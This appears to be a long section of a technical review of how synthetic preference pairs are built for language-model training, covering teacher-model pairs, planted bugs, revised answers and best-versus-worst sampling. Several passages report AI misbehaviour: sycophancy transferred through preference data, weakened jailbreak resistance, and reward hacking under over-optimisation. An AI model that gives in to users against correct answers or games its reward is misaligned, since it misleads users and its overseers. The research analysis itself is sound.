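Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, which is far simpler than a language model. Each data point is a list of d random numbers, and its true label, 0 or 1, depends on which side of a flat boundary it falls. Each model is a vector perpendicular to its estimate of that boundary. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between this vector and θ\*, the vector perpendicular to the true boundary. An angle of 36 degrees gives 80 per cent accuracy, and a right angle gives 50 per cent, which is chance.

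Two teachers, θ_c and θ_r, label every point, and a student, θ₀, learns to prefer the first teacher's label to the second's. Where the teachers agree, the two halves of the update cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. If θ_c, θ_r and θ₀ are all vectors of length one, training moves the student, on average, in the direction θ_c − θ_r.

Each arrow has a part that points along θ\* and an error part at right angles to it. Let α be the length of the part along θ\*, and e the error part. The push θ_c − θ_r then has a useful part of α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, however bad both are. The student starts to improve if

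κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ ⟨e₀, e_c − e_r⟩ > 0

The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student gets better. The second measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's error. When they align, training reinforces mistakes the student already makes. But in a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this term is usually small.

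In the paper's example, the student is 80 per cent accurate and the two teachers are 70 and 60 per cent accurate. In more than 2,000 dimensions, at least nine in ten randomly drawn pairs of such teachers will improve the student. The useful term is 0.096, and the size of the harmful term is typically about 0.013. In ten dimensions, the harmful term would be about 0.2, enough to outweigh the useful one.

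The theorem guarantees an improvement but gives little information about its size. In this example it is tiny. If the three models' errors are all perpendicular to one another, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80 to about 80.2 per cent. If training continues long past that point, the student's arrow turns towards θ_c − θ_r, which is only 57 per cent accurate and so worse than either teacher.

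The gains can be much larger when the teachers make similar mistakes, because shared errors cancel in the subtraction. If the teachers' errors pointed in the same direction, the same student could reach about 87 per cent. This is a reason to pair two models from the same family, as Geng and colleagues did in their main experiments, although none of those experiments isolates the effect. The risk is that the teachers also differ consistently in some way unrelated to accuracy, because that difference does not cancel.

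### The gap between models and the gap within a pair

Even when one model is better on average, the weaker model gives the better answer on some prompts, and on others the two answers are equally good. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the quality gap between the two models that generate the data from the gap between the two answers in a single pair. It studies both gaps on reasoning tasks, using 16,500 mathematics problems and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the policy.

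Pairing answers from two weak reasoning models also worked. DPO with s1-7B's answers preferred over s1-3B's did about as well as DPO on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, where a program had checked which solutions were correct. Training the policy to imitate s1-7B's answers made it worse.

Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected answers and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones, up to Nemotron-49B. This made little difference on mathematics, the subject of the training data, but on science questions and programming the policy improved steadily as the gap grew. The growing gap seems to involve step coherence, meaning how well each step of the reasoning follows from the last. When a judge model rated coherence on a five-point scale, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers rose from 0.96 with s1-7B for the chosen answers to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B.

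Lee and colleagues recommend making the gap between the models as wide as possible. But they never varied the rejected answers, so whenever the gap was wider, the chosen answers were also better. Nemotron-49B scores 77.0 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, against 57.7 for the policy. The gains in science could have come from the quality of Nemotron's answers as easily as from their contrast with the rejected ones.

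They also asked whether the policy was only learning to prefer correct final answers. They sampled solutions from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and built four datasets from the same 3,500 problems, one for each combination of correct and incorrect answers. All four raised the policy's mathematics score from its starting point of about 71.1 per cent, including the dataset that preferred incorrect answers to correct ones. Preferring correct answers to incorrect ones raised it the most, to 73.0, and preferring incorrect answers to other incorrect ones raised it the least, to 71.9.

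Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. It seems at least as likely that part of the gain comes from something all four datasets share, such as the effect of DPO on this kind of text, and not from any contrast between the answers. The policy improved even when both answers came from the same model and were correct, which leaves no systematic quality gap. A shared effect can't explain everything, because reversed labels did harm in Geng and colleagues' experiments, but the possibility makes gains of one or two points hard to interpret.

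Lee and colleagues paired answers from s1-32B and s1-3B and kept only the pairs with the widest gap on one of five measures of reasoning quality. The policy scored 60 per cent on hard mathematics when trained on all 16,500 pairs, and within 0.65 points of that when trained on 5,000 selected pairs. Selecting by step coherence worked most consistently. A developer could save a good deal of training this way, but rating the pairs requires a judge, which the recipe was meant to avoid. The team reports no comparison with a random sample of 5,000 pairs, so the full dataset may simply have been larger than necessary.

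### How Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used the recipe

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the largest published use of the method, in a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. To train Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers, the developers paired reasoning from Qwen3-32B with reasoning from Qwen3-0.6B. These two models average 83.2 and 35.1, respectively, on ten benchmarks.

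The developers turned to the method because imitating a stronger model had stopped improving theirs. Their 7B model averaged 70.3 after supervised fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered that to 64.5, even though Qwen3-32B is much stronger. They suspect that their model had already trained on better data. When they instead used the same answers as the chosen responses in preference pairs, the average rose to 72.9. The AIME 2025 score rose from 58.8 to 66.3, while IFEval fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

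Most of the benefit remained after the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. After this stage, the model with earlier preference training averaged 74.1 and the model without it averaged 71.9, in one run of each. Reinforcement learning also reversed the drop in IFEval scores. The preference-trained model could also solve more AIME problems within 32 attempts, which suggests that it had gained some ability and was not just producing solutions it could already find more reliably.

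Most of the recent open reasoning models had skipped preference training, and *Olmo 3* names SmolLM3 as the one exception. SmolLM3's preference pairs came from models of the same two sizes. It went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO but not reinforcement learning.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, the developers combined pairs based on model size with other preference data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) list 125,000 pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the answers of 23 models, and 10,000 longer conversations.

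### What comes along with the quality gap

Blank and colleagues investigated the source of Olmo 3's sycophancy. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models gave in. For the 7B Instruct model, the rate was 12 per cent before preference training and 32 per cent after it. Training only on the Qwen3 pairs brought the rate to 35 per cent, but it dropped to 0.6 per cent when they swapped the labels in those pairs. The pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 produced less than half of the full increase.

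The dataset contains no obvious examples of a model giving in, and only 4 per cent of it is multi-turn conversations. But Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the policy's own rate. Pukdee and colleagues' formula for labels by construction would predict this, because sycophancy counts as quality if the chosen answers come from a more sycophantic model.

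Geng and colleagues found a similar problem with safety. Their best pairing lowered the policy's average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7 per cent. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1 per cent, so the training prompts were probably part of the cause. But Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 against 71.1 per cent resistance), so the pairs were training the policy to prefer answers from the model that was worse on this measure. A developer can check for this in advance by testing both models on every behaviour that matters, not only on average ability.

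Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue more broadly against relying on two models. They took a judged dataset built for OLMo 2 1B, kept its prompts, and replaced the answers with ones from a single larger and a single smaller model. The original data improved OLMo 2 1B by 4.80 points on average. The five replacement pairings changed its score by between +0.67 and −0.88 points, with an average of −0.14. Other small policies gained from single pairings, but less than from the judged data.

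Their explanation starts from a simple formula. Suppose the larger model shows some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its answers, and the smaller model shows it in a share p_r. Guessing the label from that feature alone is then right with probability

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and the weaker model in 30 per cent, picking the answer with bullet points, and choosing at random when both or neither have them, identifies the stronger model's answer three times in four. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that. On school mathematics problems, a classifier that saw only formatting could perfectly separate the answers of one pair of models. In a dataset from many models, the model that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, so bullet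 points are less useful for predicting which answer was chosen.

These results are hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' finding that single pairings match judged data. The studies used different policies and generators, and Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 pairing that had worked best. They also left out AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark where Geng and colleagues saw their largest gain, but that can't explain the large improvements on MATH and IFEval. The recipe's success probably depends more on the particular models than its simplicity suggests.

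Curci and colleagues also tried adding variety without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and, for each prompt, drew the chosen answer from a higher tier than the rejected one. Compared with single pairings, the average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B. The gain barely changed for Mistral 7B, and the judged data still did better for all four policies they tested. Developers would still have to pay to run nine models, so this method saves only the cost of the judge.

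## What happens when a good answer is deliberately damaged or a bad one repaired?

When the two answers in a pair come from different models, they differ in all the ways those models differ, including formatting and sycophancy. A developer can avoid much of this problem by changing a small part of one answer to make the other. Both answers then have nearly the same length, tone and layout, which leaves a reward model fewer shortcuts to learn.

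### Adding noise to a policy

The idea comes from robotics, where engineers often train a policy to imitate demonstrations of a task. Such a policy seldom does better than its demonstrator. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, got past this limit by making the policy worse on purpose. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

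1. Train a policy to imitate a few demonstrations.
2. Run it at several noise levels. At level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and its usual action otherwise.
3. Label each run as better than every run with more noise.
4. Train a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, then train a new policy by reinforcement learning to maximise the reward.

For Atari video games, they used five noise levels and 20 runs at each, which turned 10 demonstrations into 100 ranked runs.

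The new policy can beat the demonstrator because the ranking indicates which changes in behaviour are improvements. In a racing game, overtaking becomes rarer and crashes more common as noise increases, so the reward model learns to reward overtaking and penalise crashes. It gives little weight to anything equally common at every noise level. Reinforcement learning can then find a policy that overtakes more often than any demonstration did.

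Brown and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. The new policy is certain to beat the demonstrations if

J(best) − J(demonstrations) > d + 2δ / (1 − γ)

J is the true expected reward. δ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and d measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the best policy's. γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The demonstrator must therefore leave enough room for improvement, and the learned reward must be accurate. With γ at 0.99, δ is multiplied by 200, so the condition for the guarantee is hard to meet.

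D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. In Breakout it averaged 94.7 points, against 59 for the best demonstration, but in Pong it scored −9.5 against 14. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower. D-REX's very high score in the game Q\*bert came from a known loophole.

The method assumes that the demonstrations are better than random play and that more noise makes the policy worse. The second assumption held closely on all nine tasks, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that it may fail in more complex domains. In language tasks, replacing words at random would certainly make an answer worse, but no competent model makes mistakes like that, so developers need edits that leave the answer readable.

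### Changing one fact

Suppose the landlord's model has written a good note about the boiler, and the developer changes one word:

- **Chosen:** The boiler repair has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. I'm sorry about the delay, and I can lend you two electric heaters until then.
- **Rejected:** The boiler repair has moved from Tuesday to Saturday. I'm sorry about the delay, and I can lend you two electric heaters until then.

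The notes match in number of letters, tone and structure, so a reward model has to check the date against the prompt to label many such pairs correctly.

Damaging or repairing an answer produces less varied pairs. Anything the two notes share, such as the offer of heaters, cancels when the loss subtracts one score from the other, so the pair gives no information about the value of the shared content.

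Brown and colleagues calculated that each randomly chosen comparison halves the range of reward functions that still fit the data, so ten would eliminate 99.9 per cent of that range. Ten pairs that all test the date are far from random, and after the first few they rule out almost nothing new. A developer who wants good coverage has to think of many kinds of flaw.

### Bugs inserted by people

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI wanted to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads code and comments on its faults. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also asked the programmers to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

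The programmers then ranked several critiques of the damaged code, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. The preference pairs were therefore pairs of critiques, which the programmers could check against the inserted bug. Raters agreed more often about which critique was better when they knew of a specific bug to look for.

The skill carried over only partly to natural bugs. Programmers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time on inserted bugs, and 63 per cent of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made. This drop probably exaggerates the loss, because the inserted bugs were harder for people to find, which weakened the human critiques. But when the team trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning alone, its advantage over ChatGPT was also larger on inserted bugs. It had learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted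 bugs.

Even so, critics trained only on undamaged code did much worse on both kinds of bug, so training on the inserted bugs helped. However, comments from an early critic did not significantly help programmers tell a correct ChatGPT solution to a difficult competition problem from an incorrect one whose errors were natural rather than inserted.

### Answers to a slightly different request

In the same year, *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2024) automated the writing of worse answers. A model answers an instruction normally, writes a related but different instruction, and then writes a good answer to that one. The second answer is the worse response to the original instruction. In the boiler example, the altered instruction might ask for a note to the plumber instead of the tenant. The rejected note would be just as well written, but addressed to the wrong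 person.

The team used these pairs to train Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge that reasons before giving a verdict. For each pair, they sampled 15 judgments and kept one that picked the intended winner, or dropped the pair if none did. They trained the model on the judgments they kept, then repeated the process with the improved judge.

The judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 88.3 per cent after five rounds. In a one-round comparison, altering the instruction worked better than asking directly for a bad answer (83.8 versus 80.7 per cent).

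The gains were smaller when people had supplied the labels. Agreement with human judgments rose from 77.8 to 78.9 per cent on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, and from 65.5 to 71.0 per cent on HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers. GPT-4 reached only 79.1 per cent on MT-Bench, so there may have been little room to improve there. But some benchmarks favour judges trained this way. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) also built many of its test pairs from closely related instructions, and a high score on such pairs is weak evidence that a judge can spot natural flaws.

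Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a successor, *J1*. They used reinforcement learning to train a judge on 17,000 altered-instruction pairs and 5,000 mathematics pairs, whose rejected answers were a model's own wrong solutions. Their 70-billion-parameter judge improved from 85.4 to 93.3 per cent on RewardBench, but only from 65.9 to 66.3 per cent on a large set of human preferences, where there was again little room for improvement because no model in their comparison exceeded 68.3 per cent. On pairs where one answer was objectively correct, the judge improved from 65.7 to 72.9 per cent. The largest gain was in mathematics (73.1 to 86.0 per cent), the only subject in which it had trained on natural errors.

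### Repairing the policy's own answer

A developer can also start from a flawed answer and improve it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this called CLAIR. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the policy, answered 32,000 prompts, and the stronger GPT-4-turbo revised each answer with as few changes as possible. The revision became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. The policy itself produced every flaw in the rejected answers, so what it learns doesn't have to transfer from planted flaws to real ones.

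In the paper's example, the policy counted two Parisian restaurants in a table that listed three. The revision corrected the number but also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so even a "minimal" revision introduced some of GPT-4-turbo's style. On average, the two answers in a pair shared only 43 per cent of their distinct tokens.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs for the same prompts. They trained the policy with DPO and with a new loss, APO-zero, which separately raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The table gives the best change, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

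| How the pair was made | Tokens in common | Best change, DPO | Best change, APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's answer and its revision (CLAIR) | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two answers from the policy, ranked by a judge | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Two answers from other models, ranked by a judge | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| Policy's answer and a fresh one from GPT-4-turbo | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers in both the first and last rows, so its ability alone can't explain CLAIR's gain. Keeping the two answers in each pair similar seems to have mattered. Unrevised answers from a stronger model did harm in the last row, but they don't always. Olmo 3 improved when a much stronger model's unrevised answers were paired with a weak model's answers instead of Olmo 3's own.

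CLAIR's lead is also less secure than it looks in the table. It disappears with DPO, which can work poorly on near-identical pairs. The table's figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints, and CLAIR's average gain with APO-zero was 2.93 points. On a later version of the benchmark, CLAIR's best result was 5.95 points, only slightly above the 5.35 for the judged policy answers, and on AlpacaEval 2.0 the judged answers did better.

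### Planted errors in reasoning steps

Developers also plant errors to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Labeling each step is expensive, but a developer who plants an error already knows where it is.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, measured how well this skill transfers. They trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) to notice errors while solving multiplication problems and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. For example, one step in multiplying 1234 by 5678 is 9872 + 86380 = 96252. A planted carry error changes the result to 106252. The next line marks the mistake, and the line after that gives the correct sum.

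To test the models, the team cut a solution off just after its first error and checked whether the model flagged it. Some errors were planted, while others were natural, made by a version of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94 per cent of planted errors but only 8 per cent of natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognised 83 per cent of planted errors and 20 per cent of natural ones. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, recognising 78 per cent of natural errors, but it corrected only 40 per cent of them, against 99 per cent of planted ones. It sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated it.

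The program that planted the errors could produce realistic ones. Given 10,000 tries at each faulty multiplication step, it exactly reproduced more than 95 per cent of the models' natural errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that the important factor is where a model tends to make errors. One plausible explanation is that randomly placed errors mostly fall on steps the model would have got right. The model could then learn to flag steps it would be unlikely to produce, and so miss its own mistakes. A separate, stronger judge might avoid this problem, but a reward model built from the policy itself is more likely to miss the same errors as the policy.

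In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) make planted errors harder to spot by recalculating every later step. In the multiplication example, the carry error would then lead to a final answer of 7016652 instead of 7006652. Without recalculation, the next line would contradict the error and reveal it. Their data helped reward models choose the best of eight solutions to logic problems, but they call the evidence of transfer to mathematics preliminary. Popular tests don't resolve the question either, since *PRMBench* (2025) also consists of correct solutions in which language models inserted errors.

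### Do stronger models find natural flaws harder?

Current models find most bugs, but they miss natural bugs more often than planted ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review 42 hardware designs without running the code. Each design came in two versions, one with a bug from a code-writing model and one with a planted bug, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6 per cent) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8 per cent). Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easy to see, while a natural bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. The result doesn't show that training on planted bugs fails, because these reviewers had no special training on them.

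Models trained on synthetic pairs can also seem to transfer to real ones by using a shortcut. Eslamloo and Roy (2026), in *RXSynth*, trained two small models on 4,275 synthetic pairs of faulty and repaired Java code, then asked them which version in each real pair contained the bug. They were right 70.4 and 74.8 per cent of the time. Always picking the shorter version would have been right 84.7 per cent of the time, because repairs usually add code. On the 36 real pairs where the repair added nothing, both models did no better than chance. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without this training, exceeded 94 per cent on the same pairs.

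*HalluPeer* (2026) reports the best case of transfer, in which a detector trained on false claims planted in scientific peer reviews found all 20 genuine false claims in 1,161 real reviews. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 83 per cent. It also wrongly flagged 22.1 per cent of the sound material, or roughly 250 false alarms. That might be acceptable for a first screening, but a reward model with the same fault would often penalise good answers.

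Developers can try to make planted flaws more like the ones a model misses. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to produce reasoning errors that fool the process reward model, while the reward model learned to catch them. This improved accuracy on mathematics by 3.4 points over the strongest alternative, and by 5.3 points on unfamiliar tasks. Realistic flaws also seem harder to repair. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine learning code, models had the most trouble repairing the bugs that a judge rated most realistic.

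Another option is to let a model make its own mistakes. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked coding agents to add features to existing software and collected the bugs the agents introduced by accident. Training on 1,200 of these bugs gave results 2 per cent better than training on 3,000 from other datasets. However, the developer no longer knows in advance which attempts are bad, as they would after damaging an answer deliberately, and can only find out by running the software's tests.

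## What is gained and lost by pairing the best of many samples with the worst?

A policy's own mistakes make useful rejected answers, but someone has to find them, and most tasks have no software tests to do it. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, gave that job to a preference model. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a base preference model on whatever labelled pairs already exist.
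2. Take a new prompt and sample N answers to it from the policy.
3. Have the base model find the best and the worst of the N.
4. Add them to the data as a pair, with the best as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one.
5. Train a new reward model on the old and new pairs together.

The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". Both answers come from the same model and prompt, so they don't differ in the ways that answers from two models or two prompts would. However, the quality of the base model limits the quality of the label.

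The base model in the paper compares two answers at a time, so the paper uses a knockout tournament to find the best and worst. After a first round between random pairs, the winners compete to find the best answer and the losers compete to find the worst. With 64 answers, this takes 94 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 2,016.

### What 64 samples did for the reward model

Pace and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on summaries of Reddit posts, using T5 models with 11 billion parameters, which are now very dated. They trained the base model on half of the human labels. They built the new pairs from the posts in the other half, ignoring the labels.

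They measured accuracy on held-out human comparisons, including a subset where the human preference was clear. They also had each reward model score 64 new summaries, then used a separate preference model to compare the highest-scoring one with a single ordinary summary.

| Pairs added to half of the human data | Accuracy | Accuracy on clear preferences | Win rate of the best-of-64 pick |
|---|---|---|---|
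| None | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| Two samples, labelled by the base model (N = 2) | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| Best sample over a random one | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Best sample over the worst (N = 64) | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

With N = 2, the new pairs were slightly harmful because the base model had to label every pair, including close ones, and its mistakes entered the training data. With N = 64, they helped at least about as much as adding the other half of the human labels. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that other models wrote many of the summaries in the human data, so those labels improved the reward model on text the policy rarely produces.

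Part of the gain in accuracy may simply reflect what the base model could already do. It was right on 72.5 per cent of the held-out pairs, the same as the new reward model. Models that compare two answers directly are often more accurate than models that score one answer at a time, but reinforcement learning needs the second kind. The new pairs may mainly have transferred the base model's ability to a model of that kind.

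Pace and colleagues also repeated the procedure, sampling from the policy after reinforcement learning and using the latest reward model as the new base. Further rounds lost some of the accuracy gained on human data but made the reward model better at choosing among the policy's own summaries, which matters more for reinforcement learning. Still, a reward model can achieve a high win rate without making fine distinctions. If it could only identify the top fifth of answers and picked among those at random, a perfect rater would prefer its pick to a randomly drawn answer 90 per cent of the time.

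### The guarantee and its weak point

The paper proves that West-of-N labels are usually correct if the base model's errors are always small. If the model's predicted probability that one answer beats another is within ε of the true probability for every prompt and every pair of answers, then the label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N grows without limit.

The proof assumes that the policy can produce some pair in which the better answer practically always wins. The base model gives that answer a probability of at least 1 − ε. With enough samples, the pair with the most one-sided prediction gets at least as high a probability from the base model, and its true probability can be at most ε lower. The label is therefore right with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε, which is 90 per cent if ε is 0.05 but only 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss, if ε is 0.25.

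The theorem's weak point is that ε has to hold for every pair. An accuracy of 72.5 per cent is an average and puts no limit on the worst case. If the base model is nearly perfect on ordinary summaries but badly overrates ones that just repeat the post's title, ε is large and the theorem guarantees nothing useful. A larger N also makes such a summary more likely to be among the samples the base model scores. If the policy repeats the title 1 per cent of the time, a repeated title turns up in 2 per cent of batches of two and 47 per cent of batches of 64.

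*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small exact example of selection by a flawed score. Before selection, the average true reward is 0.31. When the flawed score overrates outputs that are rare and bad, stronger selection first raises the true reward to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as the overrated outputs are chosen more often. When the score overrates an output that is already common, selection lowers the true reward from the start. Both flawed scores have a largest error of 0.9, so a worst-case bound like ε can't distinguish them.

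Larger experiments show a similar pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recounts a finding by Gao and colleagues that the gap between a reward model's score and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Pace and colleagues expected a downturn at some point, but their labels kept getting more accurate, as judged by GPT-4, as N grew to 64.

### What a larger N changes in the pairs

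If the quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst of N answers depends only on N and the standard deviation. The gaps in the table below come from the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*, because engineers use the same quantity to monitor factory processes.

The last column replaces the perfect judge with the noisy judge from Yang and colleagues' simple model. This judge's random error varies as much across answers as their quality does. The column's figures are approximate for N above 2.

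| N | Expected gap between best and worst, in standard deviations | Best and worst both in the top quarter | Best and a random other both in the top quarter | Label accuracy of best over worst with the noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1 in 16 | 6% | 75% |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1 in 256 | 11% | 89% |
| 8 | 2.85 | 1 in 65,536 | 16% | 96% |
| 16 | 3.53 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 20% | 99% |

The gap between the best and worst of N samples widens quickly at first and then more slowly, growing roughly with the logarithm of N, as *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) describes. Going from 16 samples to 64 adds only about 1.2 standard deviations.

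Close pairs of good answers become rare much faster as N grows. The worst of N answers is in the top quarter only if all of them are, which happens with probability (1/4)^N. A developer who builds 65,536 pairs can expect 4,096 with both answers in the top quarter at N = 2, but only one at N = 8.

Sampling more answers doesn't cause this loss by itself. If the rejected answer is picked at random from the remaining samples, pairs from the top quarter become more common as N grows. But a random answer is often close to the best, so a noisy judge mislabels more pairs. That would explain why the random version lowered accuracy in the Reddit experiment. One compromise is to reject an answer about two standard deviations below the mean.

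At N = 8, the noisy judge labels 96 per cent of pairs correctly, but in this model only half of the gap in its scores reflects quality, and the rest is error. The chosen answer leads by 2.0 standard deviations in quality and by another 2.0 in whatever the judge's error favours. If the error favours length, training on these pairs reinforces length about as strongly as quality.

A batch of 64 answers contains 2,016 possible pairs, and West-of-N keeps only the one with the highest and lowest scores. *DCRM* (2025) picks a pair from the same samples based on both their scores and how different the texts are. *AMPO* (2025) selects answers that cover the range of what the policy writes, so that training doesn't concentrate on the most obvious failures.

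### What reward do such pairs teach?

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee and colleagues assumed that a judge always finds the best answer according to a true but hidden quality, and asked what a reward model would learn from the resulting pairs.

They started with a version that is easier to analyse, in which the rejected answer comes from a separate draw. Their earlier log-ratio formula then applies, with the chance that an answer is chosen divided by the chance that it is rejected. Let F(y) be the share of the policy's answers that are no better than y, so a median answer has F = 0.5. For y to be the best of N, one of the samples has to be y and the other N − 1 have to be worse, which has a probability of about N · p(y) · F(y)^(N−1) if each single answer is rare. Dividing by p(y), the chance of drawing y as the rejected answer, and taking the logarithm gives

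r(y) = (N − 1) log F(y) + constant

If the rejected answer is instead the worst of a separate batch of N, the same reasoning gives

r(y) = (N − 1) log[ F(y) / (1 − F(y)) ] + constant

Both scores rise with F, so both put all answers in the right order. But each score depends only on an answer's rank among the policy's answers. If a policy writes hundreds of boiler notes of about equal quality, the best and worst can still get very different scores because so many others rank between them.

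The two formulas also differ greatly at the top of the range. At N = 8, the scores of answers at the 90th and 80th percentiles differ by 0.8 points under the first formula and 5.7 under the second. For the 20th and 10th percentiles, the differences are 4.9 and 5.7. Rejecting a random answer therefore gives more pairs from the top quarter but a nearly flat score there, while rejecting the worst answer gives a steep score at the top but almost no pairs to learn it from.

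In practice, both answers come from the same batch, which changes what a reward model can learn from the labels. With separate draws, the rejected answer is occasionally better than the chosen one, as in one pair in nine when the developer pairs the best of eight with a separate random draw. The reward model can learn from this frequency how far apart the scores should be, just as it can from split votes among human judges. Within one batch, the best answer always beats the worst, so the Bradley–Terry loss falls whenever the scores spread further apart. Doubling every score therefore always improves the fit of a model that already has the order right.

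The labels therefore determine the order of the answers but not the scale of the scores, which depends instead on a cap on the scores or on when training stops. The scale matters in reinforcement learning, where doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the drift penalty.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the simple formulas are still good approximations. If the scores have a cap, the reward learned from same-batch pairs approaches the reward learned from separate draws as N grows. The average squared difference between their score gaps shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) when the rejected answer is chosen at random, and exponentially when it is the worst one.

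### Wider margins and thinner coverage

According to the formulas, the margin between two answers, meaning the difference between their ideal scores, grows in proportion to N − 1. A reward model trained on limited data always gets its scores slightly wrong, but the wider margin from a large N makes these errors less likely to reverse the order of the answers.

As N grows, pairing the best sample with the worst leaves out most comparisons with middling samples. Suppose the landlord's model writes three kinds of note equally often: a good one, a passable one that gives the new date but offers no heaters, and a vague one. Ignoring batches where all the notes are alike, a third of best-versus-worst pairs at N = 2 compare the good note with the passable one. That share falls to about 4 per cent at N = 8 and about one in 650 at N = 16. At these larger values of N, nearly all the other pairs compare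 the good note with the vague one, so few pairs show how the passable note ranks against either.

The formal bounds in Pukdee and colleagues allow coverage to shrink exponentially with N but don't prove that it must. In the paper's measurements on answers to UltraFeedback prompts, coverage did fall as N grew. Coverage is also a problem for very close pairs. In an earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues varied the quality of the rejected items in a synthetic dataset and found low coverage at both extremes. Low coverage reliably went with poor accuracy, but improving coverage helped only when the margins were already wide enough.

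The later paper combines both effects in a lower bound on the share of test pairs that the reward model puts in the right order:

accuracy ≥ P( |log F(y)/F(y′)| ≥ k + M/N ) − D · C(n) / (N² k² λ)

The first term is the share of test pairs whose two answers, y and y′, are far enough apart in rank. The second is a penalty for learning from limited data. C(n) shrinks as the number of training pairs n grows, λ is coverage, and D and M are constants. The bound holds for any positive k, so we can choose the value that makes it strongest.

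The penalty depends on N through both N² and λ. If coverage fell by a fifth with every extra sample, for example, N²λ would peak at N = 9, where the penalty would be smallest. Up to that point, increasing N helps most when n is small, because the penalty is then large. With unlimited data the penalty disappears, and the rest of the bound is never worse for a larger N. So the bound explains why a large N stops being worth the extra samples, but not why a small N might be better outright.

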